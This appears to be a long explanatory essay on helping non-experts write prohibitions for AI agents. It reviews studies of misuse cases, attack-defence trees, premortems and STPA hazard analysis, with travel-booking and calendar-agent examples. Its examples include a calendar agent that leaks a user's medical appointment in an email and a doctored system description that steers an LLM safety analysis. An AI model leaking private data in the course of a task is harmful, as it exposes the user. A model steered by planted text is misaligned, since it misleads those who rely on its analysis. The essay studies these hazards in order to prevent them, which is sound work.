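Meland and colleagues conclude that the students as a group performed similarly to the experts, which is a fair conclusion about threats. In the web shop exercise, the students' models together covered 17 of the experts' 18 misuses and added many more. The one they missed was harvesting existing customers' usernames through the sign-up page.

But the conclusion depends on pooling many people's work, and a person instructing an agent is usually alone. The average pair of students listed 8.1 of the 48 misuses that all the pairs found together, or about 17%. In the exam exercise, the average group drew 3.8 of 14 threats, or about 27%. These percentages depend on how finely the researchers divided the threats, since one pair might write "information theft" where another wrote "steal password". Still, the average pair or group missed most of what the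 class found. The experts, working alone on the exam exercise, averaged 6 threats each, but they had twice as long.

The students were much weaker at deciding what to do about a threat. Twenty-four of the 31 web shop models had no weak points marked, and the students added about one countermeasure per model, compared with almost nine for the experts. In the exam exercise, three of the 13 student diagrams had nothing on the right-hand side. One expert forgot to add any barriers, which narrowed the gap in barriers between the experts and the students. Beginners writing rules for an agent may similarly think of ways to stop a bad purchase but not of ways to make one easy to undo.

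Familiarity with the setting seems to have helped. The students had all taken digital exams, and the threat they drew most often was an old-fashioned cheat sheet, perhaps hidden in a candy bar wrapper. The experts focused on technical threats. Meland and colleagues recommend combining security experts with the system's future users. Similarly, a family knows about its shared basket and the grandmother's address, which a security expert would not.

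Neither the students nor the experts turned their barriers and countermeasures into well-defined security requirements, so the exercise stopped before the last of the five steps, which would produce a rule for an agent. A count of threats also treats every threat as equally important. Even a person who identifies the right threat can write a rule that fails to prevent it. For example, someone who fears a fake payment page might write "Never buy from unknown sellers", which would block an honest new shop and allow a fake page that imitates a familiar one.

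### Law and governance students

Schiele and Gadyatskaya tested people with much less technical training. They compared 49 undergraduates, mainly from law, governance and policy studies, with 53 who were studying computer science. The first group averaged 2.5 months of programming experience and the second averaged three years. Both groups worked with attack-defence trees, which add countermeasures to an attack tree and let the attacker respond to them. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues had earlier found, in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), that 25 people understood these trees well, but all of them had a technical background.

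Both groups attended the same 90-minute lecture or could read its slides. They could then take an online quiz on reading trees, and had four weeks to draw three trees of their own as graded homework.

| Quiz topic | Law and governance students, correct answers | Computing students, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's main goal | 91% | 89% |
| The smallest steps of an attack | 40% | 70% |
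| Countermeasures | 51% | 61% |
| Complete routes to the goal | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of detail | 26% | 37% |

Only the difference on the smallest steps was statistically significant, and Schiele and Gadyatskaya treat the groups as equivalent overall. That reading is generous, because the computing students scored about 10 points higher on three of the other topics. Both groups also did badly on everything except the main goal. If an agent showed its user a tree and asked for approval, the user might well understand what the attacker wants but not how the attack works.

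The students were better at drawing trees than these scores suggest. In one task, they turned a written description of an attack into a tree. Among law and governance students, 62% of the trees matched the original on all seven of the researchers' counts, such as the number of countermeasures, compared with 65% among computing students. In another task, the students chose their own scenario. One of the researchers judged 30 of 40 trees by law and governance students to be largely complete, compared with 28 of 47 by computing students. The other criteria were coherence, clarity and conciseness, so a tree could score well even if its countermeasures would not have worked.

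An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found the opposite, with computing students clearly outperforming the rest. Schiele and Gadyatskaya think vocabulary explains much of the difference. They chose trees without technical terms, whereas two of the earlier study's trees used labels such as "sshd_bof(1,2)" that a lay reader wouldn't understand. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study varied the wording while keeping the trees the same. If it is right, an agent that asks people about misuse should write "pay with your saved card" rather than the tool's technical name.

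Even the law and governance students were not typical non-experts. They had chosen a minor in cyber security and governance, were learning to program, and knew that a grade depended on the homework. They also had a 90-minute lecture first, which a parent who wants a water filter will not sit through. Only half the students in the course agreed to take part, and they had higher final grades than the rest.

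## The premortem and what experiments show about it

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. It needs no lecture, diagram or template, so someone with no training can begin straight away. Researchers have often measured how confident people feel about a plan after a premortem. They have seldom judged the quality of the reasons for failure that people wrote down, though these matter more to someone who wants rules for an agent.

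### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a short meeting. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on an earlier book of his, adds timings and a crystal ball. Together they give six steps:

1. The team gets to know the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed. In the handout, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a complete and embarrassing disaster, but the ball is too cheap to show the cause.
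3. Everyone spends three minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of giving offence.
4. The members take turns reading out one reason each until the shared list contains them all.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items and arranges another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to stay alert to signs of trouble.

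A premortem is a meeting of about an hour in which people explain what went wrong with a plan as though it had already failed, rather than listing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Explaining a future event as though it had already happened is called prospective hindsight. Klein argues that people who worry about a plan still assume, without noticing, that it will work, and that this limits what they look for.

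One of his examples involves software for planning military air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it and the project succeeded. We can't know from this example whether an ordinary meeting would have turned up the same problem a week later.

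### What carries over to one person

A premortem has at least four parts: certainty that the event has happened, a bad outcome, time to write alone, and permission to criticise. Someone giving an agent an errand usually has no team, so only some of these apply.

Certainty and the bad outcome carry over in full, since people can tell themselves that a plan has failed. Two experiments with students suggest that both are needed. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins's review chapter, *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or cons only. Students who list cons also think about failure, but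 only as a possibility, so certainty seems to have added to the loss of confidence.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. The plan gave everyone five days to change their email password or lose access. Some students imagined it was certain that the plan had failed completely, others imagined it was certain that the plan had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group in how their confidence changed.

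Both experiments measured confidence, but a user who becomes less confident still has to tell the agent what it must never do. In the flu experiment, the students went on to write solutions, and confidence then rose most among those who had done the premortem. That rise was reasonable if the solutions were good, but a user who has just written three weak rules for an agent may feel safer than they should.

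The third ingredient, writing alone, stops the first speaker in a team from setting the direction for everyone else. A person working alone gets this benefit automatically but goes without the next step, in which team members hear what the others wrote. That could be a serious loss, since in the misuse case exercise the average pair of students missed most of what the whole class found.

A premortem gives people permission to criticise a plan, which matters less to someone who has no colleagues to offend. McDermott (2023) describes why teams need that permission. At a class in 2022, Klein gave the audience time to review the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some odd things about the order of events but had explained them away. Something similar could happen when an agent shows its user a neat itinerary and asks for comments. The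 user may see that the second flight leaves from a different airport and assume that the agent has a reason. Asking the user to imagine that the itinerary has gone wrong makes it easier to mention the airport.

There is a little direct evidence on doing a premortem alone. In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem either alone or in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence or in how well the students thought they understood the plan. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers left the comparison of reasons and solutions to later studies. In a separate experiment at the same university, in which 82 people evaluated a complicated plan, groups produced more solutions than individuals did. A prohibition is a kind of solution, so people working alone may think of fewer prohibitions, although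 two people instructing an agent together might get some of the benefit of a group.

The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, has a one-person version of the premortem called Murphyjitsu. The person imagines that the plan has failed, fixes the most likely cause, and repeats this until a failure would surprise them. The repetition may make up for some of the missing colleagues, but the stopping rule relies on the person's own sense of having covered everything, which the students who saw pruned fault trees judged poorly.

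### Thirty per cent more reasons

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins describes it, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

Klein himself writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out that this is a different claim from saying that people list 30% more reasons. Testing whether people identified reasons correctly would require comparing their reasons with what actually happened. A traveller might list ten reasons why a holiday could fail, and thirteen when told that it did fail, but the three extra reasons could all be wrong.

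*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a 2026 paper about helping clinic patients give up smoking, exaggerates the claim further. It cites the same experiment as showing that prospective hindsight improved the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%. The experiment found that people wrote longer explanations of something they had been told to imagine, not that they got better at predicting what would happen. An agent's designer who relied on the later versions of the claim would expect far too much from a single question.

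The instruction that made the lists longer both placed the event in the past and made it certain. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington separated the two and found that certainty about the outcome, rather than looking back in time, accounted for the longer explanations.

Time may still affect the kind of reason people give. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992), participants imagined themselves or another person succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. A second study, which included a delay, asked people to explain their own exam results. The researchers concluded that a change in time altered how stable, or lasting, the causes were, and that this explained earlier contradictory findings better than a shift between blaming the person and blaming the situation. Stable causes, such as "it always takes the cheapest fare", are more useful for writing rules than temporary ones,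 such as "it had a bad day", because a stable cause could affect the next trip too.

To get a longer list from its user, an agent should therefore present the failure as certain. It can also put the failure in the past in the same sentence, as in "You got home yesterday, and the trip was a disaster".

### Did the plans get better?

*Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which people carried out the plans they had evaluated. Working in small teams, 48 members of a US military officer training programme at Michigan Tech completed six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, were less inclined to fixate on one approach and made significantly fewer errors. The course took no longer overall. A later account of the experiment gives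 the number of participants as 52 and also reports fewer fouls and less fixation.

This is encouraging for anyone who thinks an hour is too long to spend on an errand. But the cadets carried out their own plans, so even a worry that nobody wrote down could change what they did on the course. When a user hands a task to an agent, a worry she doesn't mention, such as one about a tight connection, has no effect on what the agent books.

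Experiments at the same university also compared the premortem with asking people to consider the worst case. In one, 72 members of university organisations worked individually on their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the experiment with 82 people, who evaluated an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so the wording of the question affects what people look for even when it doesn't increase the number of reasons they give.

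Premortems may work better on other people's plans than on one's own, though the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show this. The idea would be worth testing with agents, because a one-line request is the user's own plan, while the itinerary drawn up from it is the agent's and probably less familiar to the user.

Gallop's 2018 dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, did examine the quality of people's answers. A black swan is a risk that is hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. Gallop compared premortems with brainstorming and found the premortem superior in three of the hypothesis tests. Collins describes the experiment, drawing on a 2016 article by Gallop and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques and then had 45 minutes to find risks in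 a plan to upgrade a torpedo. The upgrade would add a fuse to set off the torpedo near its target rather than on contact.

A panel of senior faculty members scored the teams' work without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams had foreseen the risks that project had missed, and the premortem teams did better at this too.

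This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, although 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams. The scoring doesn't suit everyday prohibitions very well, because many of the most useful ones are dull. "Never pay before you show me the total" would have saved Geoffrey Fowler from paying $31 for eggs, but a panel probably wouldn't call it creative. The participants were also professionals who knew this kind of plan from their jobs and had colleagues to question them.

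### When people blame bad luck

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), the largest study, points to a problem that matters a good deal for writing rules. It reports a pilot and three preregistered studies, with 2,345 participants in total. Preregistered means that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. The participants came from MTurk and Prolific, websites where people are paid to take part in research. They are closer to the non-experts who use agents than engineers or cadets are.

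In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of the NBA basketball playoffs. In the second, 708 made predictions for fantasy football, a game in which players score points from real matches. In the third, 615 set themselves a health goal, and in the pilot, 85 tried to solve anagrams. Payment depended on the outcome in every study except the one on health.

After setting a prediction or goal, some participants did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome (the researchers call this exercise a preparade) or an outcome that could be either good or bad. A further control group skipped the exercise. Each study compared three of these four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

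The premortem lowered confidence, as in the earlier experiments. It also led people to give more reasons outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and fewer that involved their own skill or effort. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances. Both effects were clearest in comparison with people who had imagined success. The groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results.

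Some of the difference in blame may come from the comparison group. If people who imagine success give themselves too much credit, people doing a premortem will seem to blame luck more even if their own explanations are fair. Luck is also often the right explanation in sport, because someone who has predicted the winner of a basketball series cannot stop the best player from getting injured. The health goals are a better test of whether people are excusing themselves, because people can usually change their own exercise or diet.

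Klein could also object that the participants did only part of a premortem. In his procedure, the project manager goes back through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan, whereas these participants gave their reasons and then had the option of acting. This is a fair defence of the team method, but a weaker one of an agent that only asks its user what went wrong, because that user would be in much the same position as the participants.

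An answer that blames luck doesn't help someone write prohibitions. An agent can't obey a rule about fog or about what a shop does, and software can't enforce one. If a premortem makes people think more about the weather and less about choices, they may list more reasons for failure and think less of the plan but still have nothing to forbid.

An agent's mistakes, however, are hard to classify as either the user's own actions or bad luck. The researchers sorted reasons by whether the individual could control them. A user has little control over an agent once it starts, so "it picked a terrible connection" might count as an outside cause. Yet that complaint is close to a usable prohibition. People who want to avoid blaming themselves may readily blame the agent, and the bias could then help them write rules. It could also hide their own part in the failure, such as giving the agent the wrong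 date. None of the participants had delegated anything to an agent, so we don't know whether they would have blamed it or the fog.

### Two questions about the same trip

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to "book flights and a hotel for my cousin's wedding in Lisbon". The agent can search for travel, enter her passport details, pay with her saved card or her air miles, and send messages from her email account. Before it starts, it could ask her one of two questions:

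- "The trip went wrong. Why?"
- "The agent did something you would have forbidden. What was it?"

Both describe a bad outcome as certain and in the past. The first, an ordinary premortem, leaves her free to blame anything, while the second points her to the agent's actions. The answers in the table are invented to show how the sorting works, so the number of each kind means nothing.

| Her answer | What it is | Rule it leads to |
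|---|---|---|
| **"The trip went wrong. Why?"** | | |
| "Fog closed the airport." | Bad luck | None yet |
| "I had a cold all weekend." | Bad luck | None |
| "The airline lost the suitcase with my dress in it." | Bad luck | None yet |
| "I missed my connection in Madrid." | Usable once she says how much time she needs | Never book a connection shorter than 90 minutes |
| "The hotel was awful." | Too vague | None until she says what was wrong with it |
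| **"The agent did something you would have forbidden. What was it?"** | | |
| "It spent the air miles I'm saving to visit my son." | Usable prohibition | Never use my air miles |
| "It emailed my cousin to ask when the ceremony starts." | Usable prohibition | Never contact my cousin about this trip |
| "It bought a ticket I can't cancel." | Usable, perhaps with an exception | Never buy a non-refundable ticket before I have agreed to the terms |
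| "It gave my passport number to some website." | Usable once she says which websites are acceptable | Never enter my passport number on a site I have not approved |
| "It chose a flight that the airline cancelled." | Bad luck | None |

An answer is usable if it refers to something the agent does and the agent can tell, before doing it, that the rule applies. The cancelled flight meets only the first condition, because the agent chose the flight but couldn't have known that the airline would cancel it. An answer should also give a rule that she would want on a trip that goes well. If most of the affordable tickets to Lisbon are non-refundable, a complete ban might prevent her from going, so she may prefer the version in the table, which lets her agree to the terms.

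The second question is more likely to bring out the air miles and the email to the cousin, because neither would necessarily spoil the trip. She could have a wonderful weekend and discover a month later that her miles were gone. A model can also look for failures in its own plan. Prompting one to do this reduced failures across 100 tasks in *SIMMER* (2026), but a model that hasn't been told about her son has no reason to leave the miles alone.

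The second question asks what the agent did, so she may not think of what it failed to do, such as checking whether her passport was still valid. That omission can also lead to a rule, like "Never book a flight abroad before checking the expiry date on my passport." The agent could bring out such answers by asking what it did, or forgot to do first. The phrase "something you would have forbidden" may also be just a roundabout way of asking for a list of prohibitions, and may work no better than asking for one directly. None of the experiments above tried this wording, but comparing the two would be simple enough.

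Some of the bad luck in the table can lead to rules if the agent asks a follow-up question: "What had I done that made this worse?" The fog mattered because the agent had booked the last flight that would reach Lisbon before the ceremony, so she can forbid that kind of booking. The lost suitcase mattered because the agent had chosen a fare that didn't allow a cabin bag large enough for the dress, so the rule could be "Never book a fare that makes me check in the dress". The cold doesn't lead to a rule unless she wishes she had been able to cancel. In each case, she starts with an outcome she couldn't bear, such as missing the ceremony, and works back to an action that the agent controls.

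## Hazard analysis worked through on a calendar agent

Hazard analysis turns this way of working back from an outcome into a procedure. Engineers use it on aircraft, trains and chemical plants, usually with training and plenty of time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, suits agents because it also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, an agent can correctly read a calendar, move a meeting and send an email, and still tell a colleague about its user's medical treatment.

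### From a loss to a constraint

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides hazard analysis into four steps. First, analysts name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to what and which information comes back. Third, they look for orders that would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for reasons such an order might be given. The table follows one chain through the handbook's main example, an airliner's automatic brakes.

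| Link in the chain | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable | People are injured |
| Hazard | A state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings | The aircraft slows down when it is too late to abandon take-off |
| Unsafe control action | An order that leads to a hazard in a particular context | The automatic brakes come on during a normal take-off |
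| Safety constraint | The unsafe control action turned round | The automatic brakes must not come on during a normal take-off |

A hazard has to be something the designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind that might carry the material towards a town. The traveller in Lisbon made a similar distinction when she shifted her attention from the fog to the choice of flight.

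To find unsafe control actions, analysts ask four questions about each order:

1. Could it cause a hazard if the controller does not give the order?
2. Could it cause a hazard if the controller gives it?
3. Could it cause a hazard if the order comes too early, too late or out of sequence?
4. Could it cause a hazard if the action stops too soon or continues too long?

The last question applies only to actions that have a duration, such as braking. Leveson and Thomas write that the four categories are provably complete, so every unsafe order fits one of them, but analysts still have to think of the orders.

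Each answer must include the context. A common mistake is to give the result instead, as in "The automatic brakes come on, resulting in a collision." "Never send an email that embarrasses me" has the same fault. The agent can't check before sending an email whether it will embarrass the user, but it can check whether the email mentions an appointment that the recipient isn't attending.

### The appointment in the email

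*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted version of STPA to a calendar agent. After each change to its user's calendar, the agent looks for conflicts and resolves them. It has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

In their example, the user enters an appointment for the next day, from noon to one, for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent points out that the user already has a work meeting with Bob at noon and offers to move the meeting to three. The user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues concerned, but the email also reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the agent asked the user only about moving the meeting.

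The analysis takes six steps:

1. **List the stakeholders.** The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. **List what each of them values.** The user values privacy. The others value hearing about changes in good time.
3. **Turn each value into a loss.** Privacy becomes "private information leaks", and timely communication becomes "people hear about a change late".
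4. **Find behaviour that could lead to the loss.** The agent might put private information in an email.
5. **Write a requirement for each loss that matters enough.**
6. **Make the requirement checkable**, by restating it in terms of tools and data.

The handbook also derives losses from values. This step is the easiest for a non-expert, because the user only has to say what she cares about and then imagine losing it. She doesn't need to picture an attacker or know the names of the agent's tools.

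The fifth step gives two requirements. First, a notification may include only the event's time, place, title and description. It must leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user has explicitly authorised including it. Second, when the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else attending.

The first requirement is ambiguous. It allows an email to include an event's title, and "STD treatment appointment" is an event's title. A person would understand that the requirement means the title of the meeting, but the agent has to infer this.

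The corresponding specification closes the gap by making all details of an event private from anyone who isn't attending it. Anything the agent derives from private information must be at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The user can confirm how private something is. Bob may therefore read the title of his own meeting but not the title of the appointment. Under the specification for the second requirement, the agent must send each attendee one email immediately after every call to the update tool.

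Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with a narrow job. They argue that precise safety requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents because their scope is so wide. A household agent that shops, books travel and answers email would need a much longer analysis.

### Four tiers

Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it goes through and treat it in one of four ways.

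| Tier | Effect | In the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | Each attendee must get one email after an update |
| Allowlist | Lets the call through without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no approval |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

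A prohibition such as "never tell Bob why" belongs on the blocklist. The mustlist covers harm the agent could cause by failing to act. The agent should ask for confirmation only in doubtful or high-stakes cases, because people who get too many requests stop reading them.

The makers of an agent still have to decide how strict to be. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. This would stop the agent from emailing Bob about the appointment, but it would also stop it from telling him the new time, because the agent has to list the events to find the conflict. They also suggest that an agent might ask for confirmation before emailing people outside the company, but not before emailing coworkers. In their example, coworkers learned about the appointment, so the agent would not have asked for confirmation.

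To test the approach, the researchers described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps, up to a set length, for one that breaks a rule. It quickly found sequences that put private data in an outgoing email when the policies were left out, but none when they were included. With the policies in place, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

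This shows that the rules can work together in a model of the system. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls. The result also depends on correct labels, because the check lets private data through if a tool labels it as public. The researchers did the hazard analysis themselves, so the test does not show whether a calendar's owner could have produced the two requirements.

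### Four questions about one email

The example goes straight from losses to requirements, skipping STPA's four questions. The table below applies those questions to the tool that sends email, using invented situations. The last column compares each prohibition with the two requirements.

| Question | Unsafe situation | Prohibition | Do the two requirements cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The agent moves the meeting, and Bob hears nothing | Never move a meeting without telling everyone attending | Yes |
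| Not sent | The receptionist who booked the room is not on the invitation | Never move a meeting in a booked room without telling reception | No |
| Sent | The email to Bob names the appointment | Never mention an event to someone who isn't attending it | Yes |
| Sent | The user tries out four different times in ten minutes, and Bob gets four emails | Never announce a new time until I say it is final | No, the second one demands all four emails |
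| Too early | The agent announces the new time, but the calendar rejects the change | Never announce a new time before the calendar shows it | No |
| Too late | The agent moves a noon meeting at 11:55 and emails Bob at once, but he is already on his way | Never move a meeting in the hour before it starts without asking me | No |
| Continued too long | The user cancels the meeting while the agent is still negotiating a time with Bob | Never go on negotiating about a meeting I have cancelled | No |

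In the last row, the action is a whole negotiation by email, because a single email has no duration. Doshi and colleagues want their agent to be able to negotiate this way.

The two requirements omit five of the seven prohibitions. Doshi and colleagues offer the pair as an illustration, and a full analysis would presumably find more losses, so the count isn't a fair measure of the method. It is more informative that most of the five depend on how the tools behave and the order in which the agent uses them. Someone could think hard about privacy and punctuality without realizing that a calendar can reject a change. The specification has the same gap, since it requires emails after every call to the update tool, even if the update failed.

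Asking about timing also reveals rules of the form "never do this before that". Sometimes the rule has to restrict a different tool from the one with the timing problem. In the 11:55 example, the agent sent its email as promptly as it could, so the rule has to restrict moving the meeting.

One of the new prohibitions conflicts with an existing requirement. If the agent waits to notify Bob until the user has settled on a time, it can't also notify him after every change. The user has to choose between the two, which she can do without technical knowledge.

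Asking the four questions about each tool becomes a lot of work as the number of tools grows. Three tools require 12 questions. The 538 tools in Yan's collection would require 2,152, and many of those would need several answers.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a simpler related method. Analysts take a statement of what should happen, such as "The agent tells all attendees the new time", and alter it with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "other than".

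- **No:** it tells nobody.
- **More:** it also tells them the reason.
- **Less:** it tells four of the six people, or says that the meeting has moved but not when to.
- **Other than:** it tells a different Bob, or gives the wrong time.

"More" leads to the leaked appointment, and the person answering needs only the sentence and four guide words, not a diagram of the system. None of the four words covers timing, so they would probably miss the 11:55 email. A professional study also takes a long time. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes it as labour-intensive, with extensive discussion among experts.

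### Five hours for a first analysis

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA), which did worse than misuse cases among software students. The 21 participants studied engineering or information technology. They all had some background in software for embedded systems, such as the computer in a car's brakes, but rated their experience of safety analysis as low.

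The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The researchers counted the safety requirements in each group's report and compared them with all the requirements the three techniques produced.

| Technique | Share of requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
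|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The STPA groups took the longest, but the extra time doesn't fully explain their lead, because they also found slightly more per minute than the FMEA groups. The students didn't find STPA significantly harder to use or understand. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours allowed per session, so they might have found more with longer.

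The percentages use the students' own findings as the full set, so they don't show how many requirements everyone missed or how important the listed ones were. The students also had help that someone with a calendar agent wouldn't have. They had an hour's lecture on safety engineering and two hours of training in each technique, and received design documents, instructions and a worked example. Including the lecture and training, a first STPA took about five hours, and seven people shared the work. Experiments like this one on HAZOP beginners are hard to find.

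Five hours is not enough to become good at it, either. Thomas (2024) tells newcomers in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, the slides for a short tutorial, that proficiency takes training and practice with a qualified instructor.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought people from outside safety engineering into an STPA. The system was software that helps staff in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Six people took part in three-hour mapping workshops: two from the city, two from the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who handle citizens' complaints, and two from civil society organisations. The researchers considered a full STPA too complex for the workshops, so they asked participants only to correct and extend a map of the system. The researchers then did the rest of the analysis themselves.

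The participants supplied facts that the city's public description of the software lacked. One ombudsman staff member pointed out that the citizen's data might be out of date. The researchers built this into a scenario in which a caseworker trusts the software's mistaken recommendation and a citizen wrongly loses benefits.

But the ombudsman staff added the least to the map. One of them explained that their work was "more about the human interest" and called the systems view a completely different way of thinking. Their job is to know what goes wrong for citizens, but the workshop gave them the step that depends most on knowing the system. They might well have contributed more by naming losses, though two people are too few to tell.

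### Language models that do the analysis

Much of STPA consists of repeatedly asking the same four questions, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on a car's emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that it might not be reliable enough without a person's involvement. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested software that completes parts of an analysis on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy. If accuracy here means agreement with those models, the software would get no credit for finding a hazard that the people who built them had overlooked.

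Other results are less encouraging. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote needed expert correction. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were semantically valid, which roughly means that they made sense. Models have improved a great deal since ChatGPT-4, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

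*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool in which the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and question, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply, so the tool doesn't rely on the model to be thorough. An agent's maker could use the same design, since software can read the agent's list of tools and the user doesn't need to know it.

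The length of the output is a problem for non-experts. On three conventional systems, including a medical pump, the least thorough model averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and the most thorough averaged 183, which is more than most people would read for a calendar agent.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied the tool to itself. They treated the model, the checking software and the engineer on call as controllers and asked the four questions about their actions. The hazards they found included a model call that nobody logs, a report emailed with errors still in it, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. They used such hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, and wrote 21 more for the analyses it produces.

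They then checked whether models that analysed the tool would arrive at the same rules. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, together covered all eight of the rules for running it, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. But the instructions already contained the rules, so this is weak evidence that the models worked them out independently. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered six of the eight in a run without the rules in their instructions, which is better evidence, though the average over three such runs was 4.7.

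A keyword scanner scored the analyses by searching for phrases associated with each rule, so longer text gave it more to find. When the researchers expanded the description of the tool without adding any components, the weaker pair's score rose from three to eight. A language model's scores for the same analyses, used as a cross-check, matched the scanner's only moderately. In a separate test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses, the 21 rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on a marking scheme the researchers wrote. No safety engineers scored any of the output, which Tetteh and colleagues call the most consequential gap in their validation.

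Even a good analysis by a model could make the user's own contribution worse. Siddique argues that people who start from a machine's list adopt its idea of what matters, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard of their own that isn't on it. The argument is theoretical and its figures are estimates, though it draws on research into how people rely on automation. One arrangement Siddique proposes is for the person to finish an analysis alone and only then ask the model to look for gaps. Bond and colleagues recommended the same order for lists of objectives. For a calendar agent, the user would say what she couldn't accept before seeing any of the 183 entries.

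### What the calendar's owner can answer

A non-expert can probably do some steps of the analysis well and others hardly at all. The table gives a likely division of the work, which none of these studies tested.

| Step | What the user can supply | What she needs from the agent or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | The people she knows the task affects | Names of attendees and others who appear in the records |
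| Values and losses | What she and the people close to her could not accept | Questions that make a vague value specific |
| Control actions | Very little | A complete list of what the agent can do, in plain words |
| Unsafe situations | A yes or no to a concrete example | The examples, including ones where two tools interact |
| Order and timing | Whether a delay or an early message would matter | Facts such as "the calendar may reject a change" |
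| Requirement | Approval of a plain sentence | A warning if it conflicts with another requirement |
| Specification | Very little | The translation into tools, data and labels |

Values are easy to name but often too broad to use. "Privacy" becomes "loss of privacy", which doesn't specify what the agent should keep from whom. If asked a follow-up question, she might say "Bob must not find out about my appointment", which is specific enough to use and doesn't require her to know how the agent sends messages.

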